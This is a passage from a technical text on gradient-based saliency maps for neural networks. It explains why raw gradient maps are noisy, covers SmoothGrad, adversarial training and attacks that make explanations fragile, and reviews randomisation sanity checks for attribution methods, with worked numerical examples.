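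Integrated Gradients also gave mixed results in these experiments. On BoolQ, switching from gradient × input to Integrated Gradients raised the score for Gemma-2 2B from 0.09 to 0.51 but lowered the score for Qwen-2.5 1.5B from 0.27 to zero. On five of the six data sets, Integrated Gradients scored no higher than 0.03 for the Qwen model.

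## Noise and instability in raw gradient maps

Saturation gives important features gradients near zero, but a gradient can also be large even though the score barely responds to any change of practical size. In a photograph's saliency map, these large gradients appear as bright dots scattered over both the object and the background, and the dots can move when the photograph changes slightly.

A function of one variable is enough to show the problem:

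f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The second term adds a ripple that keeps f within 0.01 of x, so on a graph from 0 to 1 the function looks like a straight line. But its derivative is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which oscillates between −9 and 11. The slope is 11 at x = 0, zero at about 0.0017 and −9 at about 0.0031. A gradient-norm map could therefore show this feature as very bright or completely black, depending on the third decimal place of the input.

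The slope of 11 predicts the change in f well for tiny changes in x, but not for larger ones. Raising x from 0 to 0.0001 raises f by about 0.0011, as the slope predicts, but raising x from 0 to 0.1 raises f by only about 0.095, while the slope predicts 1.1.

"Noise" here can mean scatter, which is a large difference between neighbouring pixels of one map, or instability, which is a large change in a pixel's map value between nearly identical images. A cause of one may not cause the other. For example, a linear model with random weights produces a map with a lot of scatter but no instability, because the map is the same for every image.

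### Fluctuating derivatives

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed in *SmoothGrad* that the derivatives of image networks fluctuate like the slope in the example. They took a photograph, added random noise too weak for a person to see, and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy version. At each step they recorded the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably. They plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest one in the whole gradient, and the fluctuations were not negligible on that scale.

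Networks built from ReLUs make such jumps likely. The logit of the two-unit network used earlier is 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 5 × ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂). At (1.99, 1), the second unit is off and the gradient is (3, 3). At (2.01, 1), it is on and the gradient is (8, −7). The logit only rises from 8.97 to 9.08 between these points. A deep network has many such switching points.

The plot covers one pixel of one photograph, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Smilkov and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture and ask for further evidence.

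### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied the same behaviour because it makes very deep networks hard to train. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, gave them random weights, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

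They also calculated how quickly the similarity disappears with depth. A gradient is a sum over all the routes through the network on which every ReLU is on. Suppose two inputs each switch on half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so each layer halves the fraction of routes that the two gradients share. After L layers, the correlation between the gradients is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for 10 layers.

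The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks (ResNets), which add each layer's input to its output. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1 for a 100-layer ResNet with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of the values between layers. They predict 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1.

This analysis applies to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen during training. The assumption about shared units also fits two unrelated inputs better than two near-copies of one photograph, which leave most units in the same state. If 99% of the active units in each layer stay active, the same counting argument gives a correlation of about 0.6 after 50 layers, and if 95% stay active, about 0.08. So depth can turn a small difference between images into a large difference between gradients, depending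 on how many units switch. The argument concerns instability and does not explain why neighbouring pixels of one map should differ.

### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that many methods were based on explanations of the noise that nobody had properly verified. They attribute the noise to networks not filtering out irrelevant features. A ReLU passes on any positive signal, whether from the object or the background, and every active unit lets gradient flow back to the pixels that feed it.

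They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They replaced a 10-by-10-pixel corner of every training image with random values and trained a network on the results. The corner had nothing to do with the labels, and accuracy barely changed, but the gradient maps were clearly nonzero there.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues marked the object in each of 100 correctly classified images and blanked out activations in the network's intermediate layers. Blanking out the activations for the object reduced the network's preference for the correct class more than blanking out those for the background. Yet the units seemed to respond to objects and backgrounds about equally often. They judged this by looking at pictures of the activations and left measuring it to future work.

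The corner experiment does not establish their conclusion that gradient maps can be untruthful. When they used the experiment to compare methods, every image had the same patch, so the network was never trained on images where the corner varied. An image network applies the same filters at every position, so its output may well change when the corner does. If it does, the gradient is right. As with suppressor variables, a feature can be irrelevant to the label and still affect the model's output.

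In the backward pass, Rectified Gradient multiplies each unit's activation by the derivative arriving there, and passes the derivative on only where the product is above a high percentile. This stops small background derivatives from growing as the backward pass multiplies them through successive layers. The resulting maps have much less background noise, but their values are no longer derivatives of the score.

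Rectified Gradient also ends by multiplying the map by the pixel values, so it shares the bias of gradient × input against pixels with values near zero. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) demonstrates this on photographs of great grey owls and recommends leaving out the multiplication, since the method still reduces noise without it.

### Pooling and striding

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, describe scatter in terms of frequency. A map is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad patches, and high frequencies alternate from one pixel to the next. Averaged over 1,000 images, gradient-based maps contained more high-frequency patterns than maps from methods that only change the input and observe the output.

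Much of the difference came from max-pooling, which sends the whole derivative back to a single position in each neighbourhood. Average pooling would divide it equally among all positions. Max-pooling leaves a pattern like a checkerboard across the image.

In ResNet-50, the high-frequency content of the gradients jumped at each max-pooling layer. The same happened in an untrained copy, which suggests that the cause is the network's design rather than anything it learned. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the gradients had clearly less high-frequency content. VGG-16 behaved similarly. The researchers also name striding, where a layer skips positions to produce a smaller output, as a cause.

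This is the best-supported explanation of scatter so far, because the experiment removed the suspected cause and observed the effect. It may not apply to every kind of network. Filtering the gradients helped a vision transformer less than it helped convolutional networks, and Muzellec and colleagues suggest that another cause may be involved in the transformer.

Their method, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. They first checked how well filtered gradients predict the output after a small change to the image. The error was close to the full gradient's and smaller than with shuffled, random or all-zero gradients. They conclude that the high frequencies are noise.

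They then chose the cut-off for each network and method that gave the best faithfulness score, which measures how the predicted probability changes as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance. On 1,280 other images, filtering raised the plain gradient's score on ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.28. A second measure, based on removing random sets of pixels, barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the second measure's bias towards high frequencies. The faithfulness score may have the opposite bias, because a filtered map ranks whole patches together, and removing a patch probably hides part of an object more thoroughly than removing the same number of isolated pixels.

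### Does the noise describe the network?

A derivative correctly describes the effect of infinitely small changes, so in one sense all the noise is real. For example, if a max-pooling unit takes the values 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47, only the first has a non-zero derivative, and a small enough change to any of the others has no effect on the output. But raising the second value by 0.02 makes it the new maximum and increases the output by 0.01.

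Some of these small-scale slopes hold only for changes too small to occur in a digital photograph. A pixel with 256 brightness levels cannot change by less than 1/255, or about 0.0039. If x in the example were such a pixel, raising it by one level from 0 would lower f by about 0.003, although the slope predicts a rise of 0.043.

Adversarial examples are evidence that the noise in gradient maps is more than harmless ripples. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly to make a network misclassify it, usually by moving each pixel a little in the direction given by the sign of its derivative, often several times. Zhang and Zhu trained an ordinary network that classified 94.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and an attack of this kind reduced its accuracy to zero.

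The effects of many pixels add up. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 0.03 in the direction that raises a logit, and the derivatives have an average size of 0.1, the logit rises by about 9. The scattered values on a gradient map can therefore have a large combined effect, even if the brightness of any one pixel means little. This supports the hypothesis, which Smilkov and colleagues also raise, that a noisy map may accurately show how the network works. The evidence so far suggests that this is partly right, since ordinary networks are irregular functions, but that the gradient also records irregularities too fine to matter.

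### The gradients of adversarially trained models

Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to such attacks. For each training image, the program searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed image.

Zhang and Zhu found that adversarial training made a network's gradient maps much sparser and made them follow the outlines of objects. Most of the maps they show are averages over 100 noisy copies of an image, but they reached the same conclusion with plain gradients.

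Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, explain why this happens. Their argument for a small limit ε on the change to each value runs as follows:

1. For a small change, the loss rises by about the sum of each derivative multiplied by the change in its value.
2. The worst change moves every value by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss.
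3. The loss then rises by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.
4. Training against the worst change is therefore roughly the same as adding a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient. Penalties of this kind tend to push many values to zero.

They tested this with EfficientNet, an image network, on ten classes from ImageNet. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is zero when all pixels have the same value and approaches 100% when a single pixel has everything:

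| Training | Gini index of the maps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.53% | 89.04% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 56.73% | 90.46% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 62.04% | 84.13% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.10 | 65.53% | 78.85% |

A little adversarial training made the maps sparser without reducing accuracy, but the sparsest maps came from the least accurate network. Gong and colleagues also trained pairs of networks with different starting weights and slightly different training data. Maps within a pair were more similar after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

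Adding the penalty directly to ordinary training did not produce clear maps in these experiments, but Srinivas and Fleuret got clearer maps by penalizing large gradients. The two teams used different networks and data, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

The cleaner map comes from an adversarially trained network, which has learned different features from an ordinary one. Zhang and Zhu repainted photographs from the Caltech-256 data set in other styles, which destroys texture but keeps shapes. Of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, an ordinary network still got 16.8% right. An adversarially trained network got 22.5% right, although it was less accurate on normal photographs (74.1% against 83.3%). The adversarially trained network's maps cannot explain an ordinary network's decisions.

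Training can also shape a map to suit its viewers. Gong and colleagues used a related method to make a bird classifier's maps better match records of where experts looked. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The network may have come to rely more on the parts that experts look at, but a map can also change a lot when the network's behaviour changes little. For example, removing the ripple from f would make its slope 1 everywhere while changing its output by at most 0.01.

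### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, works on a finished network:

1. Make n copies of the image and add independent random noise to every value of each copy. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient for each copy.
3. Average the gradients.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" expresses the noise level as σ divided by the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. Judged by eye, levels of 10% to 20% gave the best balance between sharpness and structure for Inception-v3, although the best level varied from image to image. Averaging more than 50 copies made little further visible difference. The paper reports that, in a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, with the greatest improvement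 for objects on a uniform background. Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

Baehrens and colleagues had proposed averaging earlier, in an appendix to their paper on explanation vectors. They suggested replacing each gradient with the mean of all gradients in a cube-shaped window around the point, because outliers in the training data distort the model nearby and distort its gradient even more.

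The average gradient of the noisy copies equals the gradient of their average score, so SmoothGrad's map describes a blurred version of the network instead of the original. In the example, the ripple repeats every 0.0063. With σ = 0.001, the blurred slope still swings between about −5 and 7, but with σ = 0.003 it stays between 0.89 and 1.11. At the noise levels that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, the ripple is gone and the slope is 1, which is correct for changes large enough to see.

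The accuracy of the average also depends on the number of copies. With σ = 0.1, the slopes at the noisy copies of x have a standard deviation of about 7. The average of 50 slopes then has a standard error of about 1, as large as the slope being estimated. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. Real networks may fluctuate less than this function, but a map that no longer changes visibly as copies are added can still contain large errors in individual pixels.

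### Averaging slopes or averaging their sizes

In SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues average the signed derivatives and then take absolute values. Someone who reads that SmoothGrad "averages maps" might reasonably average gradient-norm maps instead. In the example, averaging the slopes over a wide enough window gives about 1 because the ripple cancels out, while averaging their absolute values gives about 6.4, most of which comes from the ripple.

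Two related methods also discard the signs before averaging. SquareGrad averages the squared derivatives, and VarGrad takes their variance, which equals SquareGrad's value minus the square of SmoothGrad's. Suppose a model adds a second feature to the example, so that its score is f(x) + 2y. The derivative with respect to y is always 2:

| Method | x | y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: average, then absolute value | 1 | 2 | y |
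| Absolute value, then average | 6.4 | 2 | x |
| SquareGrad | 51 | 4 | x |
| VarGrad | 50 | 0 | x |

For any change large enough to see, y has about twice the effect of x, and only SmoothGrad gives this result. VarGrad gives y a score of zero because it measures how much a derivative varies, and the derivative with respect to y is constant.

It is therefore surprising that the squared forms do well on real networks. Muzellec and colleagues report these scores for ResNet-50, where a higher faithfulness score is better and the instability score is the distance between the maps of an image with and without added noise:

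| Method | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after filtering | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.003 |

One possible reason is that derivatives fluctuate most in the parts of an image that the network responds to. Their signs may differ between neighbouring pixels and noisy copies, so a signed average cancels much of the signal along with the noise. The squared forms would then be good at finding sensitive regions without estimating how much each pixel matters. Their very low instability scores may partly be an effect of scale, since squaring small numbers also shrinks the distances between them. Low-pass filtering brought SmoothGrad up to the level of the squared forms, which suggests that most of their advantage came from smoother maps. Kim and colleagues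 found hardly any difference between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on a test that removes pixels and retrains the network.

Disagreement between methods extends beyond variants of SmoothGrad. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Small changes that alter the map

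An attacker can look for the image changes that affect a map most. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if an image can be changed so that it looks the same to a person and the network gives it the same label, but its map is very different. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small image network, and on CIFAR-10 with a network of their own.

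They limited how far any pixel value could move and compared random changes with three attacks:

- The top-k attack lowers the importance of the pixels that the original map ranked highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack concentrates importance in a region that the attacker has chosen.

Each attack took up to 300 small steps and kept the most effective image that still had its original label. Attacking a gradient requires the derivative of that gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while they computed the attack. The resulting images also worked against the original network.

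All three explanation methods proved fragile. In the published examples, pixel values could change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the usual 0 to 255 range. The label stayed the same, but the bright areas of the maps shifted to parts of the photograph that a person would consider unimportant. In a medical setting, the same effect could lead a doctor to biopsy the wrong place even though the diagnosis was correct.

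Ghorbani and colleagues measured the changes with the rank correlation between the two maps and the overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels in each (about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph). Both measures compare the maps pixel by pixel, so they can exaggerate how different the maps look. If every bright dot moved by one pixel, the overlap could fall to almost zero while the maps looked the same. The mass-centre and targeted attacks are more convincing evidence because they move whole areas of importance.

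The condition that the label must not change still allows the probability to change, so a different map may partly reflect a real difference in how the network assessed the two images. That explanation does not apply to the example function, where moving x from 0 to 0.0017 changes the slope from 11 to 0 but the output by only about 0.012.

Attackers can also alter a model so that it produces misleading, even arbitrary, maps while its predictions barely change, an effect Sarpong and Commey describe as well documented.

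### Curvature

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of gradient maps to the shape of the network's function. A deep network's decision boundary consists of many nearly flat pieces that meet at angles, and the gradient near the boundary is perpendicular to it. A small change to an image near a place where two pieces meet can therefore change the gradient's direction.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*. They showed that invisible changes to an image can make its map resemble a picture chosen by an attacker while the network's output stays nearly constant. They attribute this to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves. The gradient can change by at most the distance moved times the largest second derivative along the way. For the example function, the second derivative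 reaches 10,000, so a shift of 0.003 could change the slope by up to 30, and the actual change is about 20. If the ripple had the same height but repeated a tenth as often, the limit for the same shift would be 0.3.

This account also suggests replacing the ReLUs with softplus when computing the map, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, while leaving the network that makes the predictions unchanged. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of softplus rises gradually, in one version from 0.27 at −0.1 to 0.73 at 0.1. The resulting map is harder to manipulate, but like SmoothGrad, it describes a smoother function than the one that made the decision.

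Adversarial training smooths the network itself. Gong and colleagues attacked the maps of networks trained in different ways and measured how similar the maps stayed. Even weak attacks changed the maps of ordinarily trained networks, and SmoothGrad did not prevent this. The maps of adversarially trained networks changed considerably less.

### Constant shifts of the input

The plain gradient does not change when the same constant pattern is added to every input and the network is adjusted to compensate. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed this test in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. If a unit in the first layer computes w × x + b and every input rises by m, changing b to b − w × m keeps the unit's value the same. The later layers and the predictions are then unchanged too. They argue that the explanation should not change either.

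The gradient passes because it depends on the weights and on which units are active, neither of which has changed. Gradient × input fails because its values depend on which input value is set as zero. The final multiplication in Rectified Gradient has the same weakness.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on its reference input. Suppose one network's inputs encode black as 0 and white as 1, while an adjusted copy's inputs encode black as −1 and white as 0. If the reference is a black image in both networks, its values shift along with the photograph's and the map stays the same. If the reference is zero in both, it is black for the first network and white for the second, so the maps differ. Users should therefore define the reference by what it shows, not by its numerical values.

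Passing this test is little evidence that a map is free of noise, since the example function would pass despite its ripple. The test also covers only one way of re-encoding the input. Changing a feature's units, such as converting height from metres to centimetres, alters its gradient but not its gradient × input, even though the gradient passes this test and gradient × input fails it.

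## Randomisation tests: does the map depend on the trained model?

A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't help find faults in the trained network.

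People often judge saliency maps by eye, and the tests were designed in response. An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, but Adebayo and colleagues show that its output can look strikingly similar to a saliency map. A viewer who expects a network to recognise a bird by its outline would probably accept either picture as an explanation.

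### Randomising the weights

For Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, the weight test works as follows:

1. Make a map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which computes the logits, with random numbers.
3. Make a new map of the same image and compare it with the original.
4. Randomise the next block of layers down as well, make another map, and continue until the whole network is random.

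This cascading version took 17 stages, and at each one Adebayo and colleagues also reset the biases and batch-normalisation values. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

They repeated the tests on smaller networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

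### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. A network can learn such data only by memorising it. They trained each network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images, although it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps for test images with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

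They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method produces the same map for a network trained on the random diagnoses as for one trained on the real ones, the map cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The label test is harder to interpret than the weight test. A network that memorises random labels for digit images still has to tell the images apart, and they differ only where someone has drawn a stroke. A faithful map of this network could therefore still highlight the digit. The label test also takes much longer to run. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, notes that training on random labels is slow and needs specially chosen settings.

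### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

- **Rank correlation with signs.** This compares the order of the pixels in the two maps, from the most negative value to the most positive.
- **Rank correlation of absolute values.** This compares the order of the pixels by size alone, so it is the appropriate version for gradient-norm maps.
- **SSIM, the structural similarity index.** This compares the averages, the variances and the covariance of the two maps within small windows.
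- **HOG correlation.** A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records the directions in which brightness changes in each part of a picture. The measure is the correlation between the histograms of the two maps. "Gradients" here means differences between neighbouring pixels, not derivatives of the network.

Rank correlations with and without signs can disagree completely. For the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1), the rank correlation is −1 using the signed values and 1 using the absolute values.

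To see what the measures give for unrelated maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average for each of the four measures was within 0.002 of zero. This gives a baseline for unrelated maps, but it doesn't show how high a value must be before two maps look alike to a person.

### Which methods passed

The table summarises the results of the weight test:

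| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | pass |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost no change | fail |
| Gradient × input | signs scramble, but the object stays visible | mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | signs scramble, but the object stays visible | mixed |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The label test gave similar results. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of the digit.

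For the two mixed cases, the result depends on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several more blocks had been randomised. The other three measures reflected this visible similarity. On Inception v3, the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients had the same signed rank correlations, so the gradient's better result is based on the appearance of the maps and on the other measures.

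Adebayo and colleagues also tested guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist could find either map convincing, even though the random network had learned nothing about bones.

### Why guided backpropagation barely changes

According to Wang and colleagues, Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation for networks without max-pooling because the deconvolutional network works poorly on them. At each ReLU, guided backpropagation keeps a derivative only if the unit was active and the derivative is positive.

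Discarding negative derivatives removes information about the layers above. Take the small network used earlier, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), but give the second unit a negative weight in the logit. At the input (3, 1), both units are active:

| Logit | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 3h₁ − 5h₂ | (−2, 13) | (3, 3) |
| 3h₁ − h₂ | (2, 5) | (3, 3) |
| 3h₁ − 0.5h₂ | (2.5, 4) | (3, 3) |

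The guided map is the same for every negative weight. Changing the first unit's weight from 3 to 6 would double both values, but scaling the map for display would remove the difference.

This example shows how information can disappear, but it doesn't explain why the remaining map looks like the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input, even with random weights under certain conditions.

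### Edges without training

The resemblance to an edge detector comes partly from the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-layer network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, so the image affects the derivative only by determining which nearby units are active.

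A single row of pixels is enough to see the consequence. Suppose the filter has the weights −3, 1 and 1 for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour, and the row changes from dark (1) to bright (5):

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output before the ReLU | −1 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −5 | −5 |
| Unit active? | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
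| Derivative | 0 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The row continues with the same brightness on both sides. Pixel 5, for example, feeds the active units 4 and 5 with a weight of 1 each, so its derivative is 2. It also feeds unit 6 with a weight of −3, but that unit is off.

The gradient-norm map is zero in the uniform areas and bright around the edge, even though the filter is untrained and its weights are arbitrary. With the opposite weights (3, −1 and −1), the uniform areas would all have a value of 1, and the edge would still stand out.

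A plain gradient could therefore also look much the same for different random weights in a network this shallow. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but don't show, that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers. The gradient passed the randomisation test on Inception v3, which suggests that depth weakens the effect for the gradient, perhaps because gradients in deep random networks look like noise, as Balduzzi and colleagues found.

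### Maps that multiply by the input

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps still look like the photograph for a simpler reason. Both methods multiply gradients by the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors instead of the gradient. The image's structure dominated the products, especially when most of its pixels were zero.

They also work through a linear model, w · x. Its gradient is w, so randomising the weights gives a map of white noise. Integrated Gradients multiplies w by the difference between the input and the reference, so random weights give a noisy copy of the image.

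The paper mistakenly prints this last result with w/2 instead of w. The gradient of a linear model is w at every point on the path, so its average is also w. For w = (2, 3), an input of (1, 4) and a reference of zero, the output is 14, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 14. The correct scores are 2 and 12, while the printed formula gives 1 and 6. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score leaves the map looking the same.

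In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the multiplication by running Integrated Gradients with and without it. On an Inception network, the maps without it looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the full method. They also tested seven other methods, removing the multiplication from those that normally use it. The maps changed when the weights were randomised for every method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation, and for DeepLIFT.

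The result was different for text. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The maps changed whether or not the multiplication was used, and their median similarity to the originals was close to zero. The researchers scored each word or word fragment by adding up the scores within its vector, so positive and negative scores cancelled. The vectors also have no visible structure like the outline of a bird.

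They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. But they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, which makes the comparison less direct. Rank correlation for the image maps was also near zero from the first randomised layer, with or without the multiplication. It is safer to conclude that a failure on photographs need not carry over to text.

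### What a pass proves

A method that returned fresh random noise each time, regardless of the network, would pass both tests, since its maps would never resemble each other. An inverted gradient-norm map, which gives the highest values to the pixels with the smallest derivatives, would get the same rank correlations as the ordinary map, because reversing both rankings in a comparison does not change their correlation.

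The tests can therefore rule out a method for a given purpose, but they can't show that a method is suitable. Adebayo and colleagues present them as checks to perform before using a method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise calls the weight test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

Other researchers have treated a pass as stronger evidence. *SUNY* (2023) describes the weight test as a way to check whether an explanation is reliable, then reports that its own method passes, with one photograph as an example. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already advertised a pass in its title. It modified gradient × input so that the shape of a digit disappeared from the map of a network trained on random data. This change removes a known fault, but it doesn't show that the network uses the pixels left on the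 map.

The gradient map passes the randomisation test, but this result has the same limits. It shows that the map depends on the trained weights, which already follows from the definition of a derivative. It doesn't rule out problems with saturation, suppressor variables or the choice between logit and probability.

### Does a failure depend on the task?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images can make a good method fail a randomisation test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method described both networks correctly.

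They express this as confounding, the problem that arises when a common cause affects both things under comparison. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researcher tests. To isolate the effect of training, they propose comparing trained and random networks on several tasks, including artificial ones in which the two should rely on different parts of the image. They tried three such tasks:

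- **Half-deleted digits.** A network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- **Digits with shapes.** Some pictures had a rectangle or a circle added. One network had to identify the added shape and another the digit, and both reached an accuracy of 99%.
- **Pairs of photographs.** Each image placed a photograph from one group of five classes beside one from another group, in random order. Only the first group determined the label, so a picture of an espresso and a baboon had the label "espresso". The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

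In the published examples, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed. For the pairs of photographs, the maps from the trained network highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, while the maps from a random network, and from one trained on ImageNet but not on this task, highlighted both.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. But it still failed on Inception v3, where its maps hardly changed as randomisation removed everything the network had learned. That failure is a good reason to avoid it when debugging an ordinary ImageNet classifier. These results also rest on example maps judged by eye, the kind of judgement the original tests were meant to replace.

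*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes that failing the weight test shows only that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's design is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation, not that the method is insensitive to weights in general. Yona and Greenfeld accept that explanations should depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate existing methods once the test is done carefully.

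### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that the weight test and a blurring test ranked saliency methods differently. For the blurring test, they blurred the 30 regions ranked highest in each map and measured how far the network's output fell, using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although it had done worse than all three on the weight test.

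Blurring has problems of its own, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, so the disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong. But they found a fault in the way the weight test measures similarity. The main part of SSIM compares how two maps vary within a window:

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C)

C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the score is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the expected covariance is not negative, no map can do better on average than one with zero covariance. A map of pure noise therefore gets a nearly perfect score.

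Suppose that randomising the weights leaves a pattern with a variance of 1 completely unchanged, but that each map also contains its own independent noise. The covariance is then 1, and the variance of each map is 1 plus that of the noise. Ignoring C gives these scores:

| Variance of the noise | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 |

The underlying pattern is equally insensitive to the weights in all three rows, but the noisiest method would look by far the best. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are noisy, so the test is biased in their favour.

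The gradient still passes the test for a valid reason, because its noise comes from the network's own weights and so changes when they are randomised. But a lower similarity may only mean a noisier map, so the test cannot be used to rank the methods that pass. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the score only to decide whether randomisation affects a method's maps.

Random weights can also add noise to a map. In experiments by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, attributions predicted output changes with much larger errors after the second or third randomised layer. They suggest that randomisation made the network's function less smooth and its gradients therefore noisier, to a degree that depends on how the random weights are drawn. Part of the change in a map may therefore come from this added noise rather than from the loss of what the trained network had learned.

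### What top-down randomisation leaves intact

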